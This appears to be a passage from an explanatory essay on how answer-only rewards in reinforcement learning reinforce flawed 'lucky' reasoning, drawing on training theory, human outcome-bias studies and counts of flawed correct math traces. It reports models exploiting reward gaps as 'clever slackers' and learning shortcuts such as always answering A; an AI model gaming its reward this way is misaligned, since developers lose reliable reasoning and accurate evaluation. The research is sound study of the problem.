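where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ again the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, the good mode takes over eventually. If it is zero, there is no systematic movement, and if it is negative, the bad mode takes over. A noisy checker with a positive $J$ only delays the outcome, hence the paper's title: noise affects the rate and not the fate. By Rad and colleagues' estimate, a checker with $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

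The delay can be very long, though. With a perfect checker, the speed of improvement is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, so the model improves about 127 times more slowly on a problem it solves 1% of the time than on one it solves half of the time. At $p = 0$ it doesn't improve at all, because GRPO can't reinforce a method that the model never tries. If training also penalises drift from a reference model, the bad mode shrinks to some level above zero and stays there.

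Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems while flipping the tests' verdicts at random. Accuracy started at 12.8%. After 1,410 steps it was 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% with $J = 0.7$, 13.4% with $J = 0$, and 0.16% with $J = -0.1$. These results support the claim about direction. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up, and they say they are agnostic about that.

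The kind of error also mattered. With $J$ fixed at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. The equation fits this result early in training, because when good programs are rare, a checker that also passes bad ones gives out many more rewards, which makes $\sigma$ larger and progress slower. Near the end of training, the theory predicts the reverse order, but these runs couldn't test that.

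Rad and colleagues weren't writing about lucky reasoning, but their model can be applied to it by treating the answer check as a noisy test of whether a trace is sound. The true-positive rate is then $a$, the false-positive rate is $b$, and $J$ is $a - b$. This matches Wen and colleagues' result, in which the gap between the two average advantages is $(a-b)/\sigma$. But one of the model's assumptions fits poorly here. It gives all bad modes the same false-positive rate, and in the experiment a faulty program had a fresh random chance of passing each time, whatever was wrong with it. That describes one-off luck, but not digit-cancelling on 16/64, which gives the right answer every time.

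A method that always passes is, as far as the reward can tell, a good mode. So the relevant part of the theory is what happens among good modes, and here the outcome is less comforting. Rad and colleagues show that one good mode drives out the others, and that the winner is whichever was likeliest at the start. If $y_i$ is a mode's share of the rewarded traces, it grows only while

$$y_i > \sum_j y_j^2$$

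With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum of squares is 0.38, so the first mode grows and the other two shrink. The model samples a common method more often, so GRPO reinforces it more often, which makes it even more common. An answer filter followed by perfect imitation would leave the three shares unchanged.

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by dividing out the common factor in 30% of its traces, cancels the sixes in 40%, and gets the answer wrong in the remaining 30%. Training on this problem alone will bring accuracy to 100%, but the model will still cancel the sixes. More training, larger groups or a better answer key won't change that.

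Training on a variety of problems can change this. Suppose that in each group of 16 traces, half divide by the common factor and half cancel digits. On 16/64 all 16 are right, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. On 26/64 the eight that divide get +1 and the eight that cancel get −1. One problem on which cancelling fails is enough here to make training favour dividing, and such problems are easy to find, since cancelling fails on nearly all fractions of this form.

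Neither Wen and colleagues' theorem nor the model of modes covers this step, because both deal with one problem at a time, and the benefit of variety depends on how learning carries over between problems. If the model being trained cancels digits in 16/64 and 26/64 out of the same habit, the penalty on 26/64 weakens that habit everywhere. If it tells the two fractions apart, it may stop cancelling in 26/64 but continue in 16/64. The variety must also include problems where the habit gives a wrong answer. Mishra and colleagues' always-A training set had plenty of different questions, but choosing A worked on all of them.

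When two methods earn the same reward on every training problem, a very small change in the reward can determine which one is optimal. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses this as a question of continuity, meaning whether a slight change in the reward changes the best policy (the model's way of choosing what to write) only slightly. The best achievable score does change smoothly, but the best policy may not. Suppose dividing by the common factor takes 60 tokens, cancelling the sixes takes 20, and both earn a reward of 1. Any mix of the two is then equally good. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the only optimal policy is to cancel every time, which scores 0.004 more than dividing. Adding a bonus of 0.005 for naming the common factor would make dividing every time the only optimal policy.

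Xu calls a model that exploits such gaps a "clever slacker", and argues that if only the answer counts, the model has no incentive to reason coherently. The same sensitivity lets developers steer the model towards the behaviour they want with a small bonus. Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a reward for keeping choices random, makes the best policy change smoothly again. With a strength of 0.1, for example, the gap of 0.004 would shift the split between the two methods only to about 51% and 49%. However, the model would also keep using methods that are worse. A method that scored 0.2 less than the only other method would still be used in about 12% of the traces.

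This analysis concerns the optimal policy, which training may never reach. Even a reward gap of 0.004 can matter in practice, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group where all 16 answers are right and half of the traces are 40 tokens shorter, the rewards differ only by that 0.004, and the division turns the difference into advantages of +1 and −1. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem by leaving out the division.

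### Problems solved only after many attempts

Developers often sample more traces per problem to get a right answer on the harder ones. This adds training data they would otherwise lack, but *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of it is bad. When a model fails repeatedly on a problem and then gets one right answer, the failures are evidence that it can't really solve the problem, which makes the one success more likely to be a fluke.

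Rao and colleagues use the filtering formula with $a = 1$ and the same $b$ for every problem. The value of $p$ varies by problem and has to be estimated from the pass rate. If one trace in $N$ passes, the pass rate is $1/N$, and subtracting the passes that luck would produce leaves an estimate of $p$. With $b = 0.05$, the estimated chance that the passing trace is flawed is about 5% when one trace in two passes, 16% for one in four, 37% for one in eight and 79% for one in sixteen. At one in twenty, luck alone accounts for all the passes. They also prove that the expected rate of false positives always rises with $N$ in a more careful version of the model that allows for uncertainty about $p$.

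They checked the prediction on up to eight responses per problem from Qwen3-8B. Three mathematicians with doctorates judged 300 responses that had passed the answer check, without knowing how many attempts each problem had needed. They rejected 28% of responses to problems where the first right answer came within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. With 100 responses in each group, the step from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large to be. Only one mathematician judged each response, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed. Two language models given the same task showed the same trend but rejected far fewer responses, between 7% and 24%.

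Rao and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the same $b$ for every problem is a simplification. Guessing works better on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, for instance. If the answers to hard problems tended to be difficult to guess, the effect would be weaker than the formula predicts. The human judgements suggest that the effect doesn't disappear.

They also deliberately replaced 20% of the reference answers with 0, then trained Llama-3.1-8B with a method that teaches the model to prefer a passing trace to a failing one. With 16 attempts per problem, 28.1% of the samples they counted had a trace that matched the false answer, compared with 4.3% with two attempts. But after four rounds, the model trained with 16 attempts had an accuracy of 19.1%, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with two. The extra sampling also brought in good data, which seems to have outweighed the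 bad data in this test.

GRPO gives its largest advantages to traces whose right answers are rare in their group, and these traces are also the most likely to contain flawed reasoning. This may be another reason for teams to leave out problems their model almost never solves.

### Whether final answers contain enough information about the steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning about individual steps from final results alone does not take far more data than process supervision. The usual view was that it does, because one number at the end is the only feedback on a long series of decisions.

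Their setting is a series of $H$ steps, each with its own hidden reward, where the learner sees only the total. The method is to look for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, and then train on those estimates as if someone had scored every step. Leaving aside logarithmic terms, the error in judging a new policy is at most of order

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

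where $n$ is the number of traces and $C$ measures coverage. The number of traces needed therefore grows as a power of the length and not exponentially.

Coverage is the important condition. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the training data contain it. Suppose each of 20 steps offers a choice of left or right, the choices in the training data are random, and the new policy always goes left. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, $C$ is only 2, while the corresponding ratio for whole sequences is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller ratio is enough.

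The small number may not be available for language models. If the situation at each step is the entire text so far, two traces that differ in one early word never share a situation after that word, and coverage of steps becomes as demanding as coverage of whole traces. Jia and colleagues note this when they discuss token-level preference training.

The result also has little bearing on luck, because it defines an outcome as the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards measured validity, a trace that cancelled the sixes would have a lower total than one that divided by the common factor, and the learner could distinguish them. But an answer check gives both traces 1. The theorem assumes that the final signal reflects any bad step, and that assumption fails for a lucky trace.

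They also show that one can build good step scores from outcomes by measuring how much each step raises or lowers the chance of a right answer. Training on these scores leads to the same best policy as training on the outcomes, so the same limit applies. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 raises the chance of a right answer to 100%, so it would get a high score.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about data. The paper treats reasoning as a production line with an inspection only at the end, and asks how many final results one needs to tell whether a particular step was good or bad. Each later step blurs the evidence, because good and bad beginnings can lead to the same intermediate state. If a fraction $s$ of the difference survives each step, then only $s^d$ remains after $d$ steps, and the number of results needed is at least of order

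$$\frac{1}{s^d \, \Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta^2$ measures how different the two possibilities were at first. With $s = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million results, one can judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With $s = 0.7$ the limit is about 32. Doubling the amount of data when $s = 0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps. Sampling many continuations from the same point helps only a little if their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones.

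The two results are consistent. Emadi points out that coverage gets exponentially worse with length in the setting of *The Critical Horizon*, so the favourable theorem's condition fails there. Which setting is closer to real training depends on how quickly the evidence fades, which will differ between tasks. If each step leads to a distinct next state, $s$ is 1 and the evidence doesn't fade.

The fading suggests that lucky reasoning is hardest to train away when the mistake comes early. Over many problems, first-line mistakes like the one about Bastille Day will lower accuracy, but in a long trace the connection between the first line and the result may be too weak to detect. Emadi's bound allows later steps to repair an early error, but the paper mainly addresses tasks with "sequential validity", which it defines as tasks where success requires every step to be correct. Under that definition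 $b$ is zero and there are no lucky traces, so this theory also leaves out the case in which a bad step reliably leads to a right answer.

### How the choice of problems decides what a model learns

Researchers have proved that, in at least one setting, rewarding only the final answer produces real step-by-step reasoning. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues study a small puzzle. The model receives the links of two separate chains in jumbled order and a starting point on one of them, and has to name the end of that chain. The obvious method is to follow the links one at a time. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, whatever the model wrote before it.

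They prove that a very simple transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learns to follow the links if enough training problems start near the end of a chain. It then solves longer chains too. If no training problems start near the end, the model barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

The proof shows why easy problems matter. An untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end, so its answer is right half of the time by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 20% chance of jumping at each step. If it starts three steps from the end, about half of its traces follow the links all the way without a jump. These traces succeed more often than the others, so training reinforces them. If it starts 30 steps away, only about one trace in 800 arrives without a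 jump. Nearly all the right answers are then due to luck, and the reward contains almost no information about whether following the links helps. In the filtering formula, $a$ is about 1 and $b$ is one half in both cases, and only $p$ differs.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others, and tested it on problems of complexity 15. Accuracy was 52.9% after training only on problems of that complexity, 96.2% after training on a mixture of complexities from 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mixture from 1 to 10, which included nothing as hard as the test. Training on very easy problems alone didn't work. On a simpler version of the task with a single chain of variables, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained model as following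 the efficient step-by-step method.

The proof covers a single-layer network without the usual non-linear parts, and it assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward along the chain. The paper's smaller experiments suggest that most of the other simplifications don't matter much. The puzzle's lack of a reliable shortcut matters more for the question of luck. A model that loses its place is right half of the time, so following the links has an advantage that training can detect once the model does it often enough. If a model were trained on easy fractions where cancelling digits happened to work, it would also have plenty of early success, but it would learn to cancel digits.

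## Outcome bias in people: experiments and field studies

People also give bad methods credit for good results, and psychologists have measured how much. Outcome bias is giving a result more weight in judging a decision than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality. A patient's recovery is a fair reason to think a little better of a surgeon you know nothing about. But if you already know her reasons and the odds she faced, the recovery is no further evidence that she was right to operate.

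### Judging decisions when the odds are known

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments in which participants knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, and also the result. In one case, a heart condition has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Participants rated this decision twice, once when the operation succeeded and once when the man died, with other cases in between. Their instructions were to rate the thinking behind the decision, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

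The 20 students in this first experiment rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the outcome was good. They rated the success higher in 44% of the matched pairs and the failure higher in 9%. The rest were ties, partly because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The largest gaps came when a physician chose between two diagnostic tests that were equally good on the figures given. Ratings of that choice were more than a point lower if the operation that followed failed.

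Participants judging a medical case might suspect that the physician knew something extra, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Over four such pairs, the average gap was 9.9 points. The result of the gamble affected the ratings even when he had turned it down. Participants rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

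In the last experiment, participants had better evidence than the result for judging a choice, but they mostly ignored it. The 111 participants, who were taking Baron's course on decision making, imagined another student choosing a deck of cards twice. The participant and the student would each win $20 whenever the card drawn was red. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the student chose the unknown deck first and then switched. A red card from the unknown deck is some evidence that it contains many red cards, so a student who won the first draw should have stayed, and one who lost was right to switch. The losing student therefore chose better. But of the 29 participants who read that the student had won both times, 13 became more willing to let that student decide for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student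 had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey asked eight people in the first experiment whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said that they had not taken results into account, yet each had rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. In the fourth experiment, with 29 people, the researchers used only the ratings of those who said that results shouldn't count for the judgement in question. The gap was smaller, at 2.9 points on the 60-point scale, but it also appeared in predictions of the physician's future competence. A few people thought that results were relevant. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

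Twenty students is a very small sample, and students who see both versions of a case may infer that the result is supposed to matter. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The table gives the average ratings on the scale from −3 to 3.

| Who decided | Study | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Gap |
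|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

In the replication, the gaps were 1.10 standard deviations for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, which are large effects for this kind of study. They may be somewhat inflated, because participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before they gave a rating, which may have drawn their attention to the outcome.

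In the replication, by contrast, only 44 of 705 participants said that the result definitely or probably shouldn't count. Those 44 still gave an average of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, but with so few people the size of that gap is uncertain. The evidence that people show the bias while rejecting it therefore comes from a few dozen people in all. Most of the online participants seem to have counted the result because they thought they should. If that is typical, reminding people that luck played a part may not change their judgments much, because they don't think counting the result is a mistake.

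Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so the studies can't show whether success raises people's opinion of a decision or failure lowers it. Only the effect of success matters for lucky reasoning.

### When a result is good evidence

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that judging decisions by their results is often sensible. They distinguish what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. A result can be evidence of what only the decision-maker knew. If a space shuttle explodes and you know nothing else about the launch, it is reasonable to suspect that someone decided badly. Results are also useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead the judge about what they knew. Neither reason applied in the experiments, because participants had all the information the decision-maker had.

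Other research on the subject was less careful. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised it for failing to establish that judging decisions by their results is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism depended on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of concluding A from "if A then B" and B. Lipshitz also thought the habit was worth studying whether or not it is a bias. That seems right, but the charge of fallacy is a weak objection to using results as evidence. When good decisions succeed more often than bad ones, a good result makes it more probable that the decision was good, though it doesn't prove it.

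For example, suppose that half of a hospital's decisions to operate are good, and that 95% of patients survive after a good decision and 80% after a bad one. If all you know is that a patient survived, the chance that the decision was good rises from 50% to 54%. If the patient died, it falls to 20%. Death is more informative here because most patients survive whatever the physician decides. When success is rare, success is more informative than failure. If good decisions succeed 10% of the time and bad ones 1%, a success raises the chance that the decision was good from 50% to 91%, while a failure lowers it only to 48%. The same calculation applies to filtering reasoning traces by their final answer.

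Economists have a similar rule for pay. An employer usually can't observe how hard someone works, so pay has to depend on things the employer can observe. Under Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, from *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), pay should depend on any signal that adds information about what the worker did beyond the other available signals. A salesperson's monthly sales should count because they depend partly on effort, even though they also depend partly on luck. The sales of colleagues in the same region should count too, because if everyone's sales fell, the cause is probably the local economy. Pay should not depend on a coin toss, because that would expose the worker to risk without giving the employer any information about the worker's effort.

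So it isn't a mistake to reward a result that was partly luck. The mistake is to give the result more weight than its information deserves, and once the judge knows everything else that matters, the right weight is zero. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, turned this into a model of a sports coach deciding whether to keep a game plan. The coach starts with some odds that the plan is the right one, sees the score and updates. Leaving aside the chance that circumstances change between games,

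$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L(m) \times \begin{cases} \theta & \text{after a win} \\ 1/\theta & \text{after a loss} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the margin of victory (negative for a defeat), and $L(m)$ is how much more likely that margin is if the plan is right than if it is wrong. The number $\theta$ is 1 for an unbiased coach and larger for a biased one. The margin already shows who won, so a biased coach counts the win or loss twice.

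Suppose the right plan wins by 3 points on average, the wrong one loses by 3, and scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 12. Then $L(m) = e^{m/24}$. An unbiased coach who is 60% sure of the plan will be 61% sure after winning by one point and 59% sure after losing by one, and will drop the plan only after losing by ten or more. A biased coach with $\theta = 2$ who starts equally sure will be 76% sure after winning by one point but only 42% sure after losing by one, and will drop the plan after any defeat. The model therefore predicts that how often biased coaches keep their plan jumps between one-point losses and one-point wins, which can be tested with data from real games.

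### Coaches, footballers and near misses

Lefgren and colleagues tested whether luck also affects what experts do next when, unlike people rating a stranger's decision on a questionnaire, they have a lot at stake. They first looked at how often teams chose to pass the ball instead of running with it in 5,661 American football games over 25 seasons. A team's passing habits carried over to the next game more than twice as strongly after a win as after a loss. Coaches also changed more after narrow losses than after narrow wins, and they revised their attack in response to how well their defence had played. These last two patterns are harder to justify than the first, which could be sensible because winning is some evidence that a plan works.

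The 2015 version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* studied professional basketball coaches and found the same pattern. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that, in more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Whether a team wins or loses by one point is almost pure chance, since one-point winners and one-point losers won nearly the same share of their previous five games and of their next five. Brigham Young University's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again* gives a larger effect, with coaches changing their line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The two accounts may count different games as narrow.

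The free-throw effect is smaller, but it is better evidence that coaches react to luck. A free throw is an unopposed shot, so a coach has almost no influence on how many the opponents make. Yet coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%. The researchers estimate that hasty changes after losses lead to about one extra defeat per team each season.

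Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the jump again in men's professional basketball, and also in the top women's league, college basketball and professional American football, though it has weakened over time in some of them. The pattern is solid, but it is less clear what the coaches believe. Teams often fire coaches who lose, so a coach who knows that a one-point defeat meant nothing might still change the line-up to be seen doing something. In that case the outcome bias belongs to the owners and fans, though the team abandons a good plan either way.

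An experiment by Ratner and Herbst (2005), which Lefgren and colleagues describe, removes that pressure. Students chose between two investments, and most picked the one with the clearly higher expected return. When they chose again, 23% of those who had been unlucky switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of those who had been lucky. This supports one of the conditions in Goldman and Olsson's defence of reliable methods, that people tend to reuse a method that seemed to work. It also shows that one unlucky result can lead some people to abandon a good method.

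Most of this evidence is about reactions to failure, but a study of football (soccer) comes closer to measuring the effect of a lucky success. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compares shots that hit a goalpost and went in with shots from similar positions that hit a goalpost and stayed out. Players have practically no control over which happens. On average, the two groups of players performed equally well, according to University of Technology Sydney (2019). Yet those who had scored got significantly more playing time in the next match, and higher ratings from journalists and fans. The effect was larger when the goal decided the match and when the player was not yet established.

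A lucky bounce carries no information about a player, so the right adjustment is zero for both newcomers and established players. Gauriot and Page accordingly present their result as a violation of the informativeness principle. Managers have less other evidence about newcomers, but that would justify reacting more to a newcomer's goal only if the goal were itself evidence. The stronger reaction to newcomers is worrying because luck has the most influence on the players managers know least about, and extra playing time gives those players further chances to succeed.

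A near miss is an event in which only chance prevented a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. In their first study, students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't, because the risk felt smaller to them.

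Surviving a near miss can be evidence of safety if it shows that the system tolerates faults. But when people know that chance made the difference, they should be at least as worried after the event as before. A near miss is much like a lucky reasoning trace, because it is recorded as a success and nobody looks for the flaw.

### Why the best record can belong to a worse method

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu show in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* (2012) that a long run of successes can be misleading evidence of skill, even though one might expect luck to even out. Performers differ both in skill and in how strongly chance affects their results. Those whose results depend heavily on chance are over-represented at the very top and the very bottom, so past a certain point a better record can be a sign of less skill.

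This can happen when early luck carries over into later results. Suppose 1,000 steady players each play ten rounds, with a 60% chance of winning each round regardless of earlier results. Another 1,000 streaky players have only a 50% chance of winning the first round, and every later round repeats that result. About 500 of the streaky players will win all ten rounds, and the rest will win none. Only about six of the steady players will win all ten, while about 121 will win exactly eight. So nearly 99% of the players with perfect records come from the less skilled group, while everyone who won exactly eight rounds comes from the more skilled one. A player who won eight is therefore more likely to win the first round of a new game than a player who won all ten.

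In Denrell and Liu's experiment, people still tended to assume that the top performers were the most skilled. Similarly, in more recent experiments reported in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026), people attributed success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance.

The streaky players resemble a model with repeatable luck. A model that simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes will be right in all 16 of its attempts, while one that divides by the common factor but slips in one attempt out of ten has only about a 19% chance of doing so. A perfect score on that one problem is therefore suspicious if digit-cancelling is at all common. Testing the models on other fractions, like starting a new game, would quickly reverse their order.

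### Holding people to account for process or for results

If results mislead, an organisation can judge people by how they work. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, where people answer for their results. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996). Some participants expected to justify how they had made their judgements, and others to answer for their accuracy. Having to justify the procedure improved judgement in some respects, while having to answer for accuracy didn't and could make judgements more erratic. This makes sense for a short laboratory task, because people who must explain their method have a reason to think about it, while people under pressure to be accurate may not know how to improve.

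Over a longer period the result was nearly the opposite. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned people in a months-long forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and their lead grew over time. This is probably because the tournament gave them many results to learn from and they were free to drop methods that kept failing. Forecasters who have to follow recommended methods gain little from discovering a better one.

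The main drawback of process accountability is that it rewards whatever the judge already recognises as good reasoning, so it works only as well as the judge's idea of it. DeepSeek's researchers had a similar worry when they decided not to reward R1-Zero for reasoning in human ways. People who have to justify themselves may also put their effort into writing a good justification rather than reasoning well.

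But process accountability helped forecasters share knowledge more effectively, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. People who read what these forecasters had written made better forecasts. Forecasters held accountable for both reasoning and accuracy were more accurate than those held accountable for reasoning alone, and shared knowledge better than those held accountable for accuracy alone. This is a strong argument for combining both kinds of accountability if a company wants other people or models to learn from the explanations.

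Judges who look at the process can still be swayed by the result. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which peer reviewers received one of two versions of a manuscript that differed only in whether the study had found an effect. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. Aiyer and colleagues also cite work by Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they evaluated the decision. With registered reports, the results can't sway reviewers because the journal reviews a study's methods before anyone knows the results. A developer could similarly hide the final answer from whoever grades a reasoning trace, though a model grader may work out the answer itself.

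### What carries over to training

Someone training a model is in a better position than someone judging a single case, because one-off luck tends to average out over thousands of attempts. The answer key also stays the same, whereas a coach's team and opponents change from week to week. Forecasters who got many results over several months are therefore a better comparison for training than people who rated a single operation.

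A narrow win gives a coach almost no evidence about the game plan, a problem that a longer season would solve. But more attempts don't help when a flawed method gets the same question right every time. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 always gives the correct answer, 1/4.

The psychological causes of outcome bias in people are also absent from GRPO. It has no belief that some people are lucky, no need to impress owners or fans, and no initial opinion of the trace that the result could distort. The size of the effect in people, such as the 1.36 points in the heart case, is therefore not a valid estimate of how much training over-rewards luck.

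Training by the final answer gives the outcome more weight than any of these people did. Participants in the heart case considered the result alongside the 8% risk and the five extra years of life, while an outcome reward depends on the result alone. The developer also has the trace, which the answer check ignores. If the answer were the only information available, judging by it would be a reasonable use of weak evidence, like suspecting a bad decision after a shuttle accident. Reading the trace would give the developer more evidence, though the trace may not show how the model reached its answer.

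## How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning

Several research groups have read through correct-answer traces step by step and counted how many contain a flaw. The rates they found range from about 1% to about 50%. The groups studied different models and problems, but much of the spread comes from what they counted as a flaw.

### From school problems to olympiads

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared differently trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. For each version, people read traces that reached correct answers on 200 problems and marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. The share of traces with a mistake ranged from 3.4% to 19.8% across versions.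 The version with the highest rate was trained only on its own traces, selected by their final answers. Two people read each trace, and 19.8% is the average of their rates. The rate is 7.9% if it counts only traces in which both readers found a mistake, and 31.7% if it counts those in which at least one did.

Correct answers come with flawed reasoning much more often on harder problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected solutions from twelve open models and asked people with doctoral-level training in maths to find the first wrong step. Among solutions with correct answers, the share containing an error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH (high-school competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two sets include olympiad problems. The annotators counted a missing justification as an error if the solution's validity depended on it.

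Three annotators had to agree on each label, and the researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three out of five agreed. Annotators can agree more easily that a solution has no error than on which step contains the first one. So the discarded solutions were probably flawed more often than the rest, and the true rates may be higher.

Harmless errors probably don't explain all of the rise in flawed reasoning on harder problems. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let annotators disregard minor errors that didn't affect the answer, and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning still rose with difficulty. Model size was a poor predictor of this share. On AIME problems, it was higher for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B than for a specialised maths model with only 1.5 billion parameters,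 mainly because Llama skipped steps and made logical errors more often. Llama once gave the right answer without any intermediate calculation. None of the models in the study produced the long reasoning traces that are now common.

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B do write long traces, and their developers trained both with outcome rewards. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, gave these models 146 competition problems with definite answers. The models got 117 right, and mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of those, or 49.6%. The sound share was 28 of 52 for the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad and 30 of 52 for problems from an online collection, OpenMathReasoning. For the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) it was 0 of 13. (The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning, but according to its detailed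 results this is the sound share.)

The standard was strict, since every step had to follow from the problem and the steps before it. Some of the rejected traces had clearly reached the right answer by luck. One problem was to find all non-negative whole numbers $m$ and $n$ for which $(2^n-1)(3^n-1) = m^2$. The trace covers values of $n$ up to 6 and, briefly, a couple of larger ones, then gives $n = 0$ as the only value that works. This is correct, but nothing in the trace rules out a solution at, say, $n = 50$.

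Another rejected trace contains only a harmless error. An intelligence station has four passwords and each week picks one at random from the three it didn't use the week before. The question is how likely it is to use the first week's password again in week seven. The trace's week-by-week calculation correctly gives 61/243. A check with a general formula follows, and it contains two sign errors that cancel. The answer doesn't depend on the check, so reading the other half of the 117 traces as lucky would be a mistake.

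### Six types of flawed positive

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based on its final answers and had it attempt 170 competition problems four times each. Four annotators with advanced training in maths then sorted the solutions that had correct answers but flawed reasoning into six types.

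| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't 0; the solution turns out to be $x = 2$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Finds that $n^2 + n$ is even for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused working, writes the correct $x = 1003$ with no justification | 21 |
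| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of $x$ | 15 |

Numerical coincidences and miracle steps account for 43 of the 131 cases and are the clearest examples of luck. Most cases of outcome irrelevance look harmless, though this type also includes pairs of errors that cancel. The remaining 73 cases rely on something true that the trace never establishes, which matters more when the gap is large. A reader can repair the division by $x$ in one line, but a trace that only checks three values of $n$ is missing the entire proof.

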